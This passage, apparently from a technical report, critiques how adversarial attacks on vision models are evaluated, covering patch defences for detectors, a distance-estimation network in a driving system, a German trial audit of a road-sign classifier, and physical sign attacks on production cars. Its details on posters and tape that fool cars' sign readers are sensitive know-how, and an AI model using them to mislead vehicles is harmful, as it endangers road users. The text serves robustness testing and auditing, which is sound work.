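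The ranking under adaptive attacks is even less secure. Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex or random defences are relatively robust because attackers find it hard to optimise against them. But the cases in earlier sections suggest that this difficulty may reflect a fault in the attack. The team could not trace gradients through the large segmentation model that PAD relies on. Instead of using BPDA to build a substitute gradient, they required the patch to resemble its surroundings, which may well have made it weaker. EOT is the obvious test for DIFFender, which is random, but the supplement does not describe such a test. The study therefore seems not to have tested either defence with a gradient attack suited to it.

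The study's more secure finding is that how accurately a defence locates the patch, which is all some defence papers report, is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, protected detectors best. Against an attack called TC-EGA, NAPGuard's outline of the patch had an IoU of 49.23% and AP rose by 23.79 points. PAD's outline had an IoU of only 21.38%, but AP rose by 28.37 points. A rough mask may still remove enough of the pattern to disable it, and a more accurate one may leave the part that fools the detector. In tests with printed patches, PAD also mistook people for patches and erased them from the image.

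Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the AP of the attacked object instead, which they found consistent with real protection. That agreement is nearly guaranteed by definition, because AP measures whether the detector still finds the object. Their useful result is that patch-finding accuracy is not a substitute for AP.

They also describe natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, as hard to defend against, because most defences raised AP very little. But defences had less AP to recover under one such attack, GNAP, which left the undefended detectors at 73.48%, compared with 36.57% under the T-SEA attack. With NAPGuard, AP was 81.26% under GNAP and 79.21% under T-SEA, so the natural-looking patches were not the greater threat to that defence.

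The supplement also covers one inventing attack, a patch meant to make detectors report a person. Here a high AP means that the attack works. The patch scored 35.43% on the undefended YOLOv2, for which the researchers had designed it, and 2.99% on another detector, SSD. PAD and NutNet reduced the score to zero on all six detectors tested. DIFFender and Zmask raised the score on SSD to about 12%, but the supplement names only Adyolo as making results worse. A detector that never reports a person would also score zero, so these results mean little without the hiding results and the clean scores.

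Two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard (2021) and ObjectSeeker, offer a mathematical guarantee for patches of limited size and number. With one T-SEA patch per person, they kept about 69% AP on YOLOv3, compared with 87.42% for NutNet. That comparison favours NutNet because a better attack could lower its score. The guarantees hold against every attack within those limits, but they cover fewer objects than the detector finds in an ordinary test.

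Retraining three of the defences on the new collection of patches raised AP by 15.09 points on average, including on patches left out of the training. An attacker can respond by training new patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeated this cycle several times and found that a hardened detector recovered only part of its lost performance against a later generation of patches.

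### The chance level for a distance

For a model that outputs a number, the chance level is the error of the best constant guess. Suppose the car ahead is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70 metres away in five photographs. The constant with the smallest average absolute error is the median, 30 metres, and its errors of 20, 10, 0, 10 and 40 metres average 16. An attacker whose budget is large enough to turn every photograph the same grey can make the model give one answer for all five. A working attack with this budget must therefore produce an average error of at least 16 metres, and usually much more.

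This check needs absolute or squared errors, because positive errors (overestimates) and negative errors (underestimates) can cancel when averaged. A model that always predicts 34 metres, the mean of the five distances, has errors of +24, +14, +4, −6 and −36, which average zero. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues used mean squared error in an early attack on a network that predicts a car's steering angle.

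### Distance estimates in a driving system

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system sold for ordinary cars. The network estimates the distance to the car ahead from video. They used random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (the PGD variant used in AutoAttack) and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch from frame to frame. All four changed only the part of the image that shows the car ahead. The paper gives formulas containing ε but no value for it.

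The table gives the average signed error in metres, relative to the model's own predictions for the unaltered frames. A positive error means that the predicted distance to the car is too large.

| Attack | Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| FGSM | None | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack | None | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
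| Auto-PGD | None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Auto-PGD | Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Auto-PGD | Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Auto-PGD | Diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| Auto-PGD | Training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Noise | Random resizing, padding or noise | 4.51 | −0.21 | −11.44 | −24.18 |
| Noise | Diffusion model | −1.06 | −1.33 | −4.32 | −5.27 |
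| Noise | Training on mixed attacks | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −43.04 |

Without a defence, the attacks rank in the expected order, and the errors are by far the largest at close range. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a nearby car fills more of the image and gives the attacker more room. That could explain why the errors drop after 20 metres, but not why they then stay level. A car at 70 metres covers less than a fifth of the pixels it covers at 30 metres, yet Auto-PGD causes about the same error at both distances.

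Randomisation seems to solve the problem at close range only because it damages the estimates. Its errors are almost the same under Auto-PGD as under noise, which is nearly harmless without the defence, so the defence must cause most of them. If the cars were on average in the middle of each range, the errors in the noise row correspond to estimates of about 15, 30, 39 and 46 metres for real distances of 10, 30, 50 and 70, so the estimates vary only about half as much as the real distances. The diffusion model has a milder form of the same fault, and it takes one or two seconds per image, which is too slow for driving.

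Other defences increased some errors. Reducing the number of colour levels raised the average error under FGSM from 18.34 to 19.47 metres at close range, and from 4.25 to 6.04 metres in the next range. Median blur raised the error in that second range to 6.19 metres. According to the paper's discussion, blurring removed more than 10 metres of error under both FGSM and Auto-PGD, but its tables show reductions of only 0.74 and 8.88 metres at close range.

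The strangest result is an average error of −43.04 metres at long range under random noise. Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that training on mixed attacks harms long-range estimates. But the same model's average errors at that range are below 1.5 metres under FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack, and random noise should not do nearly 30 times as much damage as Auto-PGD. The figure may be a misprint, or large positive and negative errors under the other attacks may have cancelled out in the average. Absolute errors would help to distinguish these explanations.

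The study tests the distance estimate and not the braking, so it does not establish whether an error of 34 metres for a car less than 20 metres away would be dangerous. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this gap as common in studies of attacks on vehicle perception, which rarely establish whether the car would do anything dangerous.

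### Stop signs and an attack in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues also attacked a YOLOv8 detector that they had trained to find only stop signs. These are some of its scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5. RP2 is an attack that makes printable changes to a sign.

| Attack | No defence | Median blur | Diffusion model | Training on mixed attacks | Training on RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70.49% | 94.64% | 99.45% | 90.57% | 55.13% |
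| FGSM | 72.65% | 85.49% | 97.81% | 88.63% | 40.78% |
| Auto-PGD | 95.09% | 98.84% | 99.50% | 87.90% | 88.13% |

Without a defence, one step of FGSM did far more damage than Auto-PGD, and random noise did slightly more than FGSM. Under the checklists, either result is a reason to stop and repair the attack. Chen and colleagues link Auto-PGD's limited effect to the single-class task. More likely, the attacks had different budgets or Auto-PGD optimised an unsuitable loss. Because Auto-PGD did almost no damage, its results cannot show that any defence works.

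Training on RP2 images lowered all three scores, with the FGSM score falling by almost 32 points. The retrained models may have been tested on a different selection of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The other gains may also be overestimated. For adversarial training, the researchers split a set of already attacked images into training and test sets. They apparently made those images using the original detector and did not attack the retrained ones. If so, the test images are transfer attacks, which are usually much weaker than attacks on the retrained model itself.

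### Which checks the two studies ran

The entries below are inferences from the published tables and descriptions. Either team may have run checks that it did not report.

| Check | Patch-defence benchmark | Driving study |
|---|---|---|
| Defended model on unaltered images | Run for nine defences | Reported only for contrastive learning, another training method |
| Attack on the undefended model | Run, and most attacks work well | Run, but Auto-PGD barely works on stop signs |
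| Growing budget | Patch size and number varied, apparently not up to full cover | Not run, and no budget stated |
| Plain patch as a control | Not reported | Not reported |
| Many steps against one | Not reported | Correct order for distances, wrong order for stop signs |
| More attack steps | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attack on the complete defence | Run, but without a gradient for PAD | Apparently not run |

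In the benchmark, a plain patch would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of covering part of the person. A plain black patch would also give the right target score for several defences, which replace the attack patch with a black rectangle and so leave part of the person hidden even when removal is perfect. That score may be well below the clean score of 92.70%.

The benchmark includes a small sweep over the number of patches, in which two defences scored higher against three patches per person than against two. On YOLOv3, PAD's AP rose from 80.24% to 81.31%, and DIFFender's from 67.23% to 68.02%. In both cases, the attack with three patches was therefore weaker than it could have been. The rises are about a point each and may come from chance, since the same pattern has to work on every image.

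For the driving study, the easiest next step would be to run Auto-PGD on the undefended stop-sign detector at a range of perturbation budgets and report each one. If the detector's score stayed near 95% as the budget grew, the attack would need fixing before anyone used it to compare defences.

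## A German trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier

Unlike a research paper, an audit has to turn a doubtful score into a pass or a fail. In 2022, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) tried out how this might work for AI in vehicles. Its partners in the project, AIMobilityAuditPrep, were ZF, a large supplier of car parts, and TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT), which tests IT security. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the project and its trial audit of a road-sign classifier. The trial included a PGD attack that did suspiciously little damage, although the verdict based on it was right.

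### Fifty requirements

Existing safety and security standards for vehicles did not cover the particular weaknesses of neural networks. Alagarswamy and colleagues went through these standards, kept what applied to AI and filled the gaps. The result was a list of 50 requirements on performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation. (They left fairness and privacy for later work.)

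Every requirement has a grade for each of the four risk levels in ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A system's level, from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D, depends on how exposed people are to a hazard, how well someone could control it and how severe the injuries could be. The grades run from "not recommended" to "highly recommended", so an auditor can select fewer requirements for a low-risk system.

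Requirement 7, which is highly recommended at all four levels, states that "the performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." In the conference slides *Towards Secure AI Systems*, BSI's von Twickel (2023) links it to the stress and fault-injection tests in ISO 26262. The requirement does not define performance, the worst case or the allowed error. Someone has to define all three for each application, and those definitions largely determine how hard the test is.

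For the trial, the team compared ten uses of AI in vehicles. They dropped seven, either because attacks seemed unrealistic or because the models would be too large and suitable data too scarce. Of the other three, they chose a traffic-sign assistant because it was the simplest to test, although lane keeping and detecting road users matter more for safety. Such an assistant only displays signs to the driver, but the team assumed that it might count as ASIL A if another system used its output to regulate the car's speed.

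In a real driving assistant, a detector finds the sign and a classifier then identifies its type. The trial covered only the classifier, so it did not test attacks that hide a sign from the detector. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs in 43 classes. The network had no defence, and its training images included no randomly altered copies.

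### Requirement 7, step by step

For each requirement, the auditors chose the parameters, carried out the procedure and gave a verdict. For Requirement 7, they measured performance by accuracy, set the pass mark at more than 90% and took heavy rain as the worst case. They reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistant with 90% accuracy would still be reliable enough. Alagarswamy and colleagues present these values only as examples and say that experts would have to justify them for a real product.

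The team added simulated rain to test images with an image-processing library and counted the classifier's correct answers. They then repeated the test with a different worst case, a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The exact counts are in von Twickel's slides.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | – | – | Above 99% | – |
| Simulated heavy rain | 2,031 | 549 | 78.72% | Fail |
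| PGD, budget of 0.3 | 552 | 2,028 | 21.40% | Fail |

To pass, the classifier needed at least 2,323 correct answers out of 2,580, so it could make up to 257 errors. The total equals 43 × 60, and the rarest signs in the GTSRB test set have 60 images each, so the team probably took 60 images of every sign. If so, a classifier could misread every stop sign, every no-entry sign and every image of two more classes, and still pass with 240 errors. An audit of a real product would need a separate mark for each sign, or at least for those where a mistake is dangerous.

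The rain test is also milder than the term "worst case" implies. It apparently used one simulated rain pattern per image, and the worst of many patterns would cause more errors. The 78.72% accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as is accuracy under an attack.

The classifier also met two other requirements in the trial. The first was that the datasets be independent, and the code showed that the team had split the data into three separate sets before training. The second was that the model's decisions be explained. The auditors used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the answer, on 60 images of each sign and found that the centre mattered most. This is weak evidence, because the sign is in the centre of nearly every GTSRB image. The highlighted area would look much the same if the network relied on some meaningless detail of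 the sign instead of its figure, colour or shape.

### Is 21% a believable score?

Uniform guessing among the 43 signs would score 2.3%. This is also the chance level if the test images included 60 of each sign. If they instead followed the proportions of the full GTSRB test set, always guessing the most common sign would raise the chance level to 5.9%. That sign, the 50 km/h limit, accounts for 750 of the full set's 12,630 images. The attacked classifier got 552 images right, compared with 60 or about 153 at these two chance levels.

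A classifier can score above chance here, because an attack can turn every image uniformly grey only if its L∞ budget is at least 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, the attack can darken a white pixel only to 0.7 and lighten a black one only to 0.3, so a black figure on a white sign keeps at least 40% of its contrast.

For an undefended network, however, 21.40% accuracy is suspiciously high, because a working PGD attack at 0.3 should have left almost none. On that scale, 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 pixel levels, more than nine times the standard budget of 8. Gao and colleagues' ten-step attack on an undefended classifier of German signs left 46.90% accuracy at a tenth of the 0.3 budget. Tadessa and colleagues' multi-step attack left 5.19% at a third of the 0.3 budget or less, although they used American signs and a weaker network.

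The attack was therefore probably weaker than its stated budget suggests. Neither the paper nor the slides give the norm, the pixel scale, the number of steps or the step size. The table shows how several possible settings would affect the attacker.

| Possible explanation | What the attacker could really do | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale from −1 to 1 | Change each value by up to 38 levels | Measure the changes in the saved images |
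| Pixel values divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225 | Change each value by up to 17 levels | Measure the changes in the saved images |
| L2 norm instead of L∞ | Change each value by about 1.4 levels, if spread evenly over a 32 × 32 image | Measure the changes in both norms |
| Too few or too small steps, such as ten steps of 0.01 | Move each value at most 25 levels from its starting point | Double the number of steps |
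| Gradients that vanish because the network is overconfident | Make no progress on some images | Count zero gradients, then use a loss that ignores the scale of the scores |
| An attack that returns its last image instead of its best | Find some adversarial examples and then lose them | Check the network's answer after every step |

The first explanation is the least convincing on its own. Even 38 levels is more than Tadessa and colleagues' attack used on either reading of their pixel scale, and their attack left the classifier with a much lower score. A limit of 17 levels or a small L2 budget might explain the score without any fault in the attack. It is also plausible that the attack moved too little, because 0.3 is the usual budget for MNIST digits and the team may have combined it with steps suited to a smaller budget.

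The attack in EMPIR's evaluation mistakenly moved images away from the predicted label instead of the true one, but that mistake cannot explain the figure here. The network's clean accuracy was above 99%, so it got at most 25 of the 2,580 images wrong before the attack, and correcting all of them would add only 25 right answers.

A sweep of the attack budget would distinguish between most of the remaining explanations. If the cause is the norm or the pixel scale, accuracy should keep falling above 0.3 and soon reach zero. If the attack starts from the original image and can move only 0.1, accuracy should be flat from 0.1 onwards. If gradients vanish, some images will still be classified correctly even when the budget covers the whole pixel range.

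Measuring a few saved images is even quicker, but a random starting point can make that check misleading. It may shift some pixels by nearly the full budget before the first step, so the largest change would look right even if the steps themselves could hardly change the pixels. The tester should therefore also double the steps.

### The earlier study by BSI and LatticeFlow

BSI had encountered a similar puzzle before. In *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), researchers from BSI and LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that tests AI models, examined two undefended GTSRB classifiers. One was a large network first trained on ordinary photographs, and the other was a smaller version trained only on signs. On unaltered images, the large network scored 99.0% and the smaller one 97.4%.

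For each kind of alteration, the researchers searched a stated range for a version of the image that the network got wrong. The robustness score is the share of correctly classified images for which the search found no such version. For example, a score of 86.5% for rotations up to 15 degrees means the search found a rotation that caused an error for 13.5% of those images. Searching a range comes closer to the worst case than testing a single rain pattern, but the score is still an upper bound on robustness.

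Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation and simple changes in brightness and hue. Under L∞ pixel changes, about half the images were robust for the smaller network and virtually none for the larger one, even though the larger one was more accurate on clean images. Berghoff and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the networks' structure and input resolution. The smaller network may really have been more robust at the perturbation budget they used, but an attack poorly suited to it would give the same result. Robustness on half the images is high enough for an undefended network to justify testing it with a second attack.

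Scores also depended heavily on how the researchers defined the worst case. They fell sharply when parts of an image could lighten or darken independently, and were very low when the researchers placed a virtual sticker on the sign. Combining changes also lowered scores. For example, one score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for doing both. A classifier that passed separate tests for rain and for an attack could therefore still fail when both occur at once.

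Berghoff and colleagues suggested replacing single scores with plots of robustness across the whole range of an alteration. For pixel changes, this means running a perturbation sweep. Berghoff and von Twickel worked on both that study and the trial audit, but the audit reported results for only one perturbation budget.

### Why the fail stands

Although something had weakened the PGD attack, it still caused 2,028 wrong answers, and the pass mark allowed only 257. A stronger attack could only have added to that number. The failing verdict could therefore be wrong only if the images were altered by more than the permitted amount, as happened in the first critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

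The manufacturer would have better grounds for disputing the choice of budget. Most CIFAR-10 photographs become unrecognisable at a budget of 0.2. Road signs are bolder, so they may stay recognisable at larger budgets, but any driver would notice changes of 76 levels across a whole sign, and few attackers could make them.

The pass mark may be impossible for any classifier to reach. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can turn every test image in which no colour value exceeds 0.6 into the same grey square with a value of 0.3, and a deterministic classifier always gives that square the same label. If such dark images make up 30% of the test set, with all signs equally common among them, the classifier can label at most one in 43 of them correctly under this attack. That is 0.7% of the whole set, so no classifier can score more than 70.7%. An auditor can check whether a pass mark of 90% makes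 sense by counting the dark images before running any attack.

Even when the mark is not provably impossible to reach, it is far above what known defences achieve. In 2024, the best CIFAR-10 model on the *RobustBench* ranking had a robust accuracy below 75% at 8/255, a far smaller budget. The comparison is rough because signs are easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Still, if a defended classifier scored above 90% at a budget of 0.3, a broken attack would be a much more likely explanation than a robust model.

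### How the same attack could produce a false pass

Suppose the manufacturer responds to the failed audit by rounding colour values to multiples of 16, which leaves PGD without a gradient. The auditor repeats the procedure with the same settings, starting PGD from the original image, and the classifier scores nearly as well as on unaltered images, perhaps 99%. Errors drop from 2,028 to about 25, and the verdict changes from fail to pass.

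The auditor chose the parameters in advance, ran the attack as described and compared the score with the pass mark. None of these three steps would reveal that an attacker who uses BPDA could still fool the network.

If PGD started from a random point, it would return images with strong random noise. The noise could push accuracy below 90%, so the classifier might fail the audit by accident. The manufacturer could probably fix that by training on noisy images, and the classifier would again pass without any real protection against an attacker.

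The sweep easily detects this defence, since accuracy would still be about 99% at a budget of 0.5, where the ceiling is 2.3%. It would not detect a defence that halves the attack's effect at every budget, such as the noisy classifier described earlier. An audit meant to certify defended models therefore needs both a sweep and attacks designed for the defence.

Alagarswamy and colleagues' procedure treats a pass and a fail alike, although a pass needs much stronger evidence. It also has no third verdict for an attack that does not work, so an auditor who finds one has to call the result a pass or a fail, when "not yet testable" would be more honest.

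### The order of checks

An audit should begin with the cheapest checks and with those that could invalidate everything after them. For this classifier, assuming 60 images of each sign, a reasonable order is:

1. Write down the attacker's knowledge, the norm, the pixel scale, the budget and the pass mark. Compute the chance level from the labels, and use the dark images to check that the mark is attainable.
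2. Classify all 2,580 unaltered images twice. More than 99% should be right, and the answers should be the same both times. If they differ, the system is random and the attack will need EOT.
3. Classify a grey square, the test images with random noise, and the test images with every value moved up to 0.3 towards mid-grey. These need no gradient, and any serious attack should do more damage.
4. On ten images, check that the gradient exists, is not zero and leads to a higher loss, and that the loss does not jump about close to the image. Repair the attack with BPDA or EOT if necessary.
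5. Run PGD at budgets of 0.5 and 1. At most 60 images may survive at 0.5 (normally far fewer), and none at 1. If more do, stop and repair the attack.
6. Run PGD at the required budget and at a series of smaller ones. Save the altered images, measure them separately, and count an image as broken if any attack broke it at that budget or a smaller one.
7. If 258 or more images are broken at the required budget, record a fail and stop.
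8. Otherwise, double the steps, change the loss, add AutoAttack, and design an attack for the complete defended system. Attack the system without its defence, and run the binarization test, which plants a known weakness.
9. Record a pass only if at least 2,323 images survive all of these attacks together and the attacks themselves have passed their checks. If the attacks cannot be repaired, record that the system is not yet testable.

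For the attacks in steps 5 and 6, 100 PGD steps, each one twenty-fifth of the budget, would give ample reach. One such run on 2,580 images takes about as much compute as 774,000 forward passes, and runs at ten budgets take about 7.7 million. A ResNet-18 is small enough that one modern graphics card should finish this in a few hours at most. Step 8 takes the most work, because a person or an AI agent has to understand the defence first.

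*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) recommends first assessing risk by how close an attack is to real use. It proposes four levels, from theoretical work unconnected with any driving system to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. PGD on cropped photographs would rank low on this scale. Alagarswamy and colleagues also say that physical attacks, which change the scene itself, are a larger threat and more important to test. That is a reason to add physical tests, but there is little reason to call a classifier robust in either setting if it fails under small digital changes.

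### What to demand and what to record

Most importantly, the auditor needs the manufacturer to provide the system that will run in the car, including the code that prepares the images. A written description is not enough because it can omit steps, such as the undocumented rounding step in Sabre. The auditor also needs access to the network's parameters and gradients, and a list of every component that is random, blocks gradients or can refuse an image. A copy of the system without the protective parts lets the auditor test the attack on its own.

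Manufacturers should also hand over the results, settings and altered images from their own strongest attacks. If they used adversarial training, they should name the attack they trained on so that the auditor can include a different one. The test images should be new to the manufacturer, because the GTSRB test set is public and anyone could tune a classifier to it.

The audit record must contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit. The next table compares what such a record should contain with what the trial's paper and slides give for the PGD test.

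| Entry | Given for the trial |
|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 without a defence (the paper's summary mentions two networks, but its experiments describe one) |
| Input size and preparation of images | No |
| Test images | 2,580 images, but not how the team selected them |
| Accuracy without attack | Above 99%, without an exact count |
| Budget | 0.3 |
| Norm and pixel scale | No |
| Number and size of steps, starting point, loss | No |
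| Accuracy at other budgets | No |
| Correct answers under attack | 552 |
| Results for each sign | No |
| Measured size of the changes | No |

These gaps are understandable in a short paper meant to demonstrate a procedure. BSI published the project's full results separately in *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). Its *Automated driving as an AI application area* also lists documentation for the test software, where such settings would belong. A real audit should report these settings next to the verdict, since readers need them to interpret the score.

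The record should also identify the exact version of the model and its image-processing code. If a software update changes either one, a pass for the old version is no evidence about the new one. Rerunning the saved images on the new version is a quick first test, but it is only a transfer attack, because the images were made to fool the old version. If they no longer fool the classifier, the auditor still has to run a new attack on the updated version.

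### The follow-up project

The successor project, AIMobilityAudit, had the same three partners, with BSI as the client. B2B Cyber Security reported that ZF's AI laboratory would carry out the project by September 2024 and that the project would develop concrete test criteria. Von Twickel's plans included more complex systems, industry-grade products and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. They also included tests of how well current protective measures work, and a weak attack could do the most harm in those tests.

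In January 2025, BSI submitted a technical guideline, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*, to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. Its subject and date suggest that it came out of AIMobilityAudit. BSI published its report on cybersecurity in road traffic that September. According to *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a summary of BSI's findings by the consultancy ADVISORI, the project developed a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems, but large gaps remain in standards and in requirements that an auditor can verify.

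According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI: Cyber security in road traffic* (2025), the road-traffic report also treats manipulated inputs to a vehicle's AI as a new risk. But most of the 107 vulnerability and incident reports that BSI had processed over the previous year or so were of a more familiar kind and required access to a component or at least physical proximity to the vehicle.

BSI has since turned to AI audits in general, and in July 2026 it published A5, a draft framework for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, with comments open until the end of August, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports. A general framework has to leave many parameter values to the auditors, because a suitable budget for a sign classifier would make no sense for a speech recogniser. It can still require auditors to show that their attack works. Without this requirement, two auditors could follow the same process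 with different step sizes and reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier.

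## Altered road signs and commercial cars

In the German trial, the auditors could inspect the classifier and compute its gradients. Someone testing a commercial car usually sees only which sign appears on the dashboard, so they have to develop the attack on another model that they can inspect. If the car still reads the altered sign correctly, it may be robust, or the attack may work only on the model it was developed on.

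### The first large measurement

In September 2024, Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine posted the first large measurement of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. They presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in early 2025. According to UC Irvine (2025), the team tested three representative attack designs from the research literature on cars from top-selling brands, including attacks meant to hide real signs and attacks meant to make cars detect signs that weren't there.

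Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but this success did not carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier work on research models had suggested. No attack on a speed-limit sign succeeded, although the university's announcement mentions those signs alongside stop signs.

One likely reason the team found is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, even if the detector misses it in later frames.

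Suppose the camera takes n frames as the car approaches, and let aₜ be 1 if the attack fools the detector in frame t and 0 if it doesn't. Research papers often report the average of aₜ. If a single detection is enough to store a sign, the outcome of the whole pass is instead

hiding: min over t of aₜ  and  inventing: max over t of aₜ.

A hiding attack must work in every frame, whereas an inventing attack has to work in only one. The table is calculated for 30 frames, which are assumed to be independent. A camera taking 15 frames a second records about that many over the last 30 metres at 50 km/h.

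| Success per frame | Hiding succeeds on a pass | Inventing succeeds on a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 26% |
| 5% | 0% | 79% |
| 50% | 0% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 4% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 74% | Almost 100% |

Real frames are not independent, because an attack tends to fail at particular distances or angles. An attack that fools the detector everywhere within 20 metres will fail on every pass if the car can read the sign at 25 metres. If a system required several detections before storing a sign, hiding a real sign would be easier than in the table, and making the system store a nonexistent one would be harder.

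The Irvine team created new measures of attack success that account for sign memory, and used them to rescore earlier attacks. Some of the results contradict claims in the original papers. Wang told UC Irvine that memory makes hiding a sign harder but faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

Some of the low success rate is therefore real robustness. Unlike gradient masking, sign memory hinders every hiding attack, however well designed. But it helps attacks that try to make a car detect a nonexistent sign, so it cannot explain why those fail. An obvious possible explanation is that the attacks were developed on a different model.

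### How a failed attack can look like a robust detector

Researchers have mistaken a failed attack on road signs for robustness. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, recount a dispute from 2017. Lu and colleagues found that two common detectors withstood the altered stop signs known at the time, and claimed that "standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs". Those signs came from work on classifiers, which don't have to find the sign in the scene. Lu and colleagues then attacked one of the detectors directly and fooled it, although outdoors this took large, visible changes. The same changes fooled the other detector.

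The newer study *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It introduces DiffSign, an inventing attack that uses an image generator to make posters that detectors mistake for signs, and compares it with an older attack, SIB, on eight undefended detectors with 1,000 digital test scenes. The figures are success rates for fake stop signs.

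| Detector | SIB, built on YOLOv3 | DiffSign, built on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5% | 82.2% |
| YOLOv11 | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% | 100% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| SSD | 1.8% | 81.8% |

A tester who had only SIB would have concluded that YOLOv5 was almost immune. Yet SIB does work on its own source model, where it reaches 98.6%, so confirming that an attack breaks a known weak model is not enough. The tester also needs to try it on other weak models that were not used to build it.

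DiffSign also worked on real cars. The research team drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past posters meant to imitate a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. Each car made ten passes per scenario on a sunny afternoon, and the team cleared the sign memory between passes. The overall success rate was 97%, which would fit 29 successes in 30 passes. The attacks that failed on speed-limit signs in the Irvine study were different and may have been tested on other cars, so the two results don't conflict. But those failures are not evidence that commercial systems in general resist fake speed limits.

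### Two older tests on real cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a production car around a test track in the Negev desert, past clean and altered speed-limit signs. They had no access to the car's classifier but read its output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and at different times of day.

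That 40% is a share of selected signs. The team started with about 1,500 candidates, showed them to a camera on a television screen, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in over 90% of the views in which it recognised the clean sign. They then chose by hand which of those to print. An attacker can be just as selective, so the procedure is fair, but the figure is a poor guide to how often an unselected sign would succeed. Before the experiment, the team had expected a yield below 5%.

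The results also depend on how the attacks are scored. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the car did not react to the altered sign, because they considered ignoring suspicious signs a valid defence. In a test of whether an attack can hide a sign, the same outcome would count as a success. Morgulis and colleagues did count it as a success when the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute.

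A year later, the security company McAfee reported a test of two 2016 Teslas with an older Mobileye camera. Its researchers began with four computed stickers on a 35 mph sign, which the camera read as 85. They then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, but one short strip of ordinary tape was still enough. This sweep over altered area showed that the attack needed no computed pattern, so the weakness lay in how the camera read the digits rather than in a special vulnerability to adversarial patterns.

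The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team made 125 runs over four days with various alterations, and that the strip of tape succeeded in 25 of 43 runs, or 58%. If each run has a 58% chance of success, three runs in a row will all fail about 7% of the time. When all three runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still 63%. The limit falls to 26% after ten failures in ten runs, and to 7% after 43 in 43. These limits assume independent runs, so ten failed attacks on one sunny afternoon give weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

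### Checks that need no gradient

Most of the earlier checks have a physical counterpart. The table lists results that a tester should investigate before interpreting the attack.

| Check | Worrying result |
|---|---|
| Pass the clean sign repeatedly, between runs with the altered one | The car often misses or misreads it |
| Cover the sign completely | The car still displays it |
| Put up a genuine copy of the sign that the attack imitates | The car doesn't display it |
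| Replace the computed pattern with a plain one of the same size | It works just as well |
| Film each pass and run the attack's source model on the video | The source model isn't fooled |
| Increase the altered area up to full cover | The car reads the sign correctly as often as before |

A covered sign serves the same purpose as the grey image in a digital sweep. A hiding attack can at most remove the sign from view, so if the car still displays the limit with the sign covered, it must be getting the limit from another source, such as a map or the memory of an earlier pass. Any hiding attack would then fail, however good it was. The tester should clear the memory and use a location or a limit for which the map cannot supply the answer.

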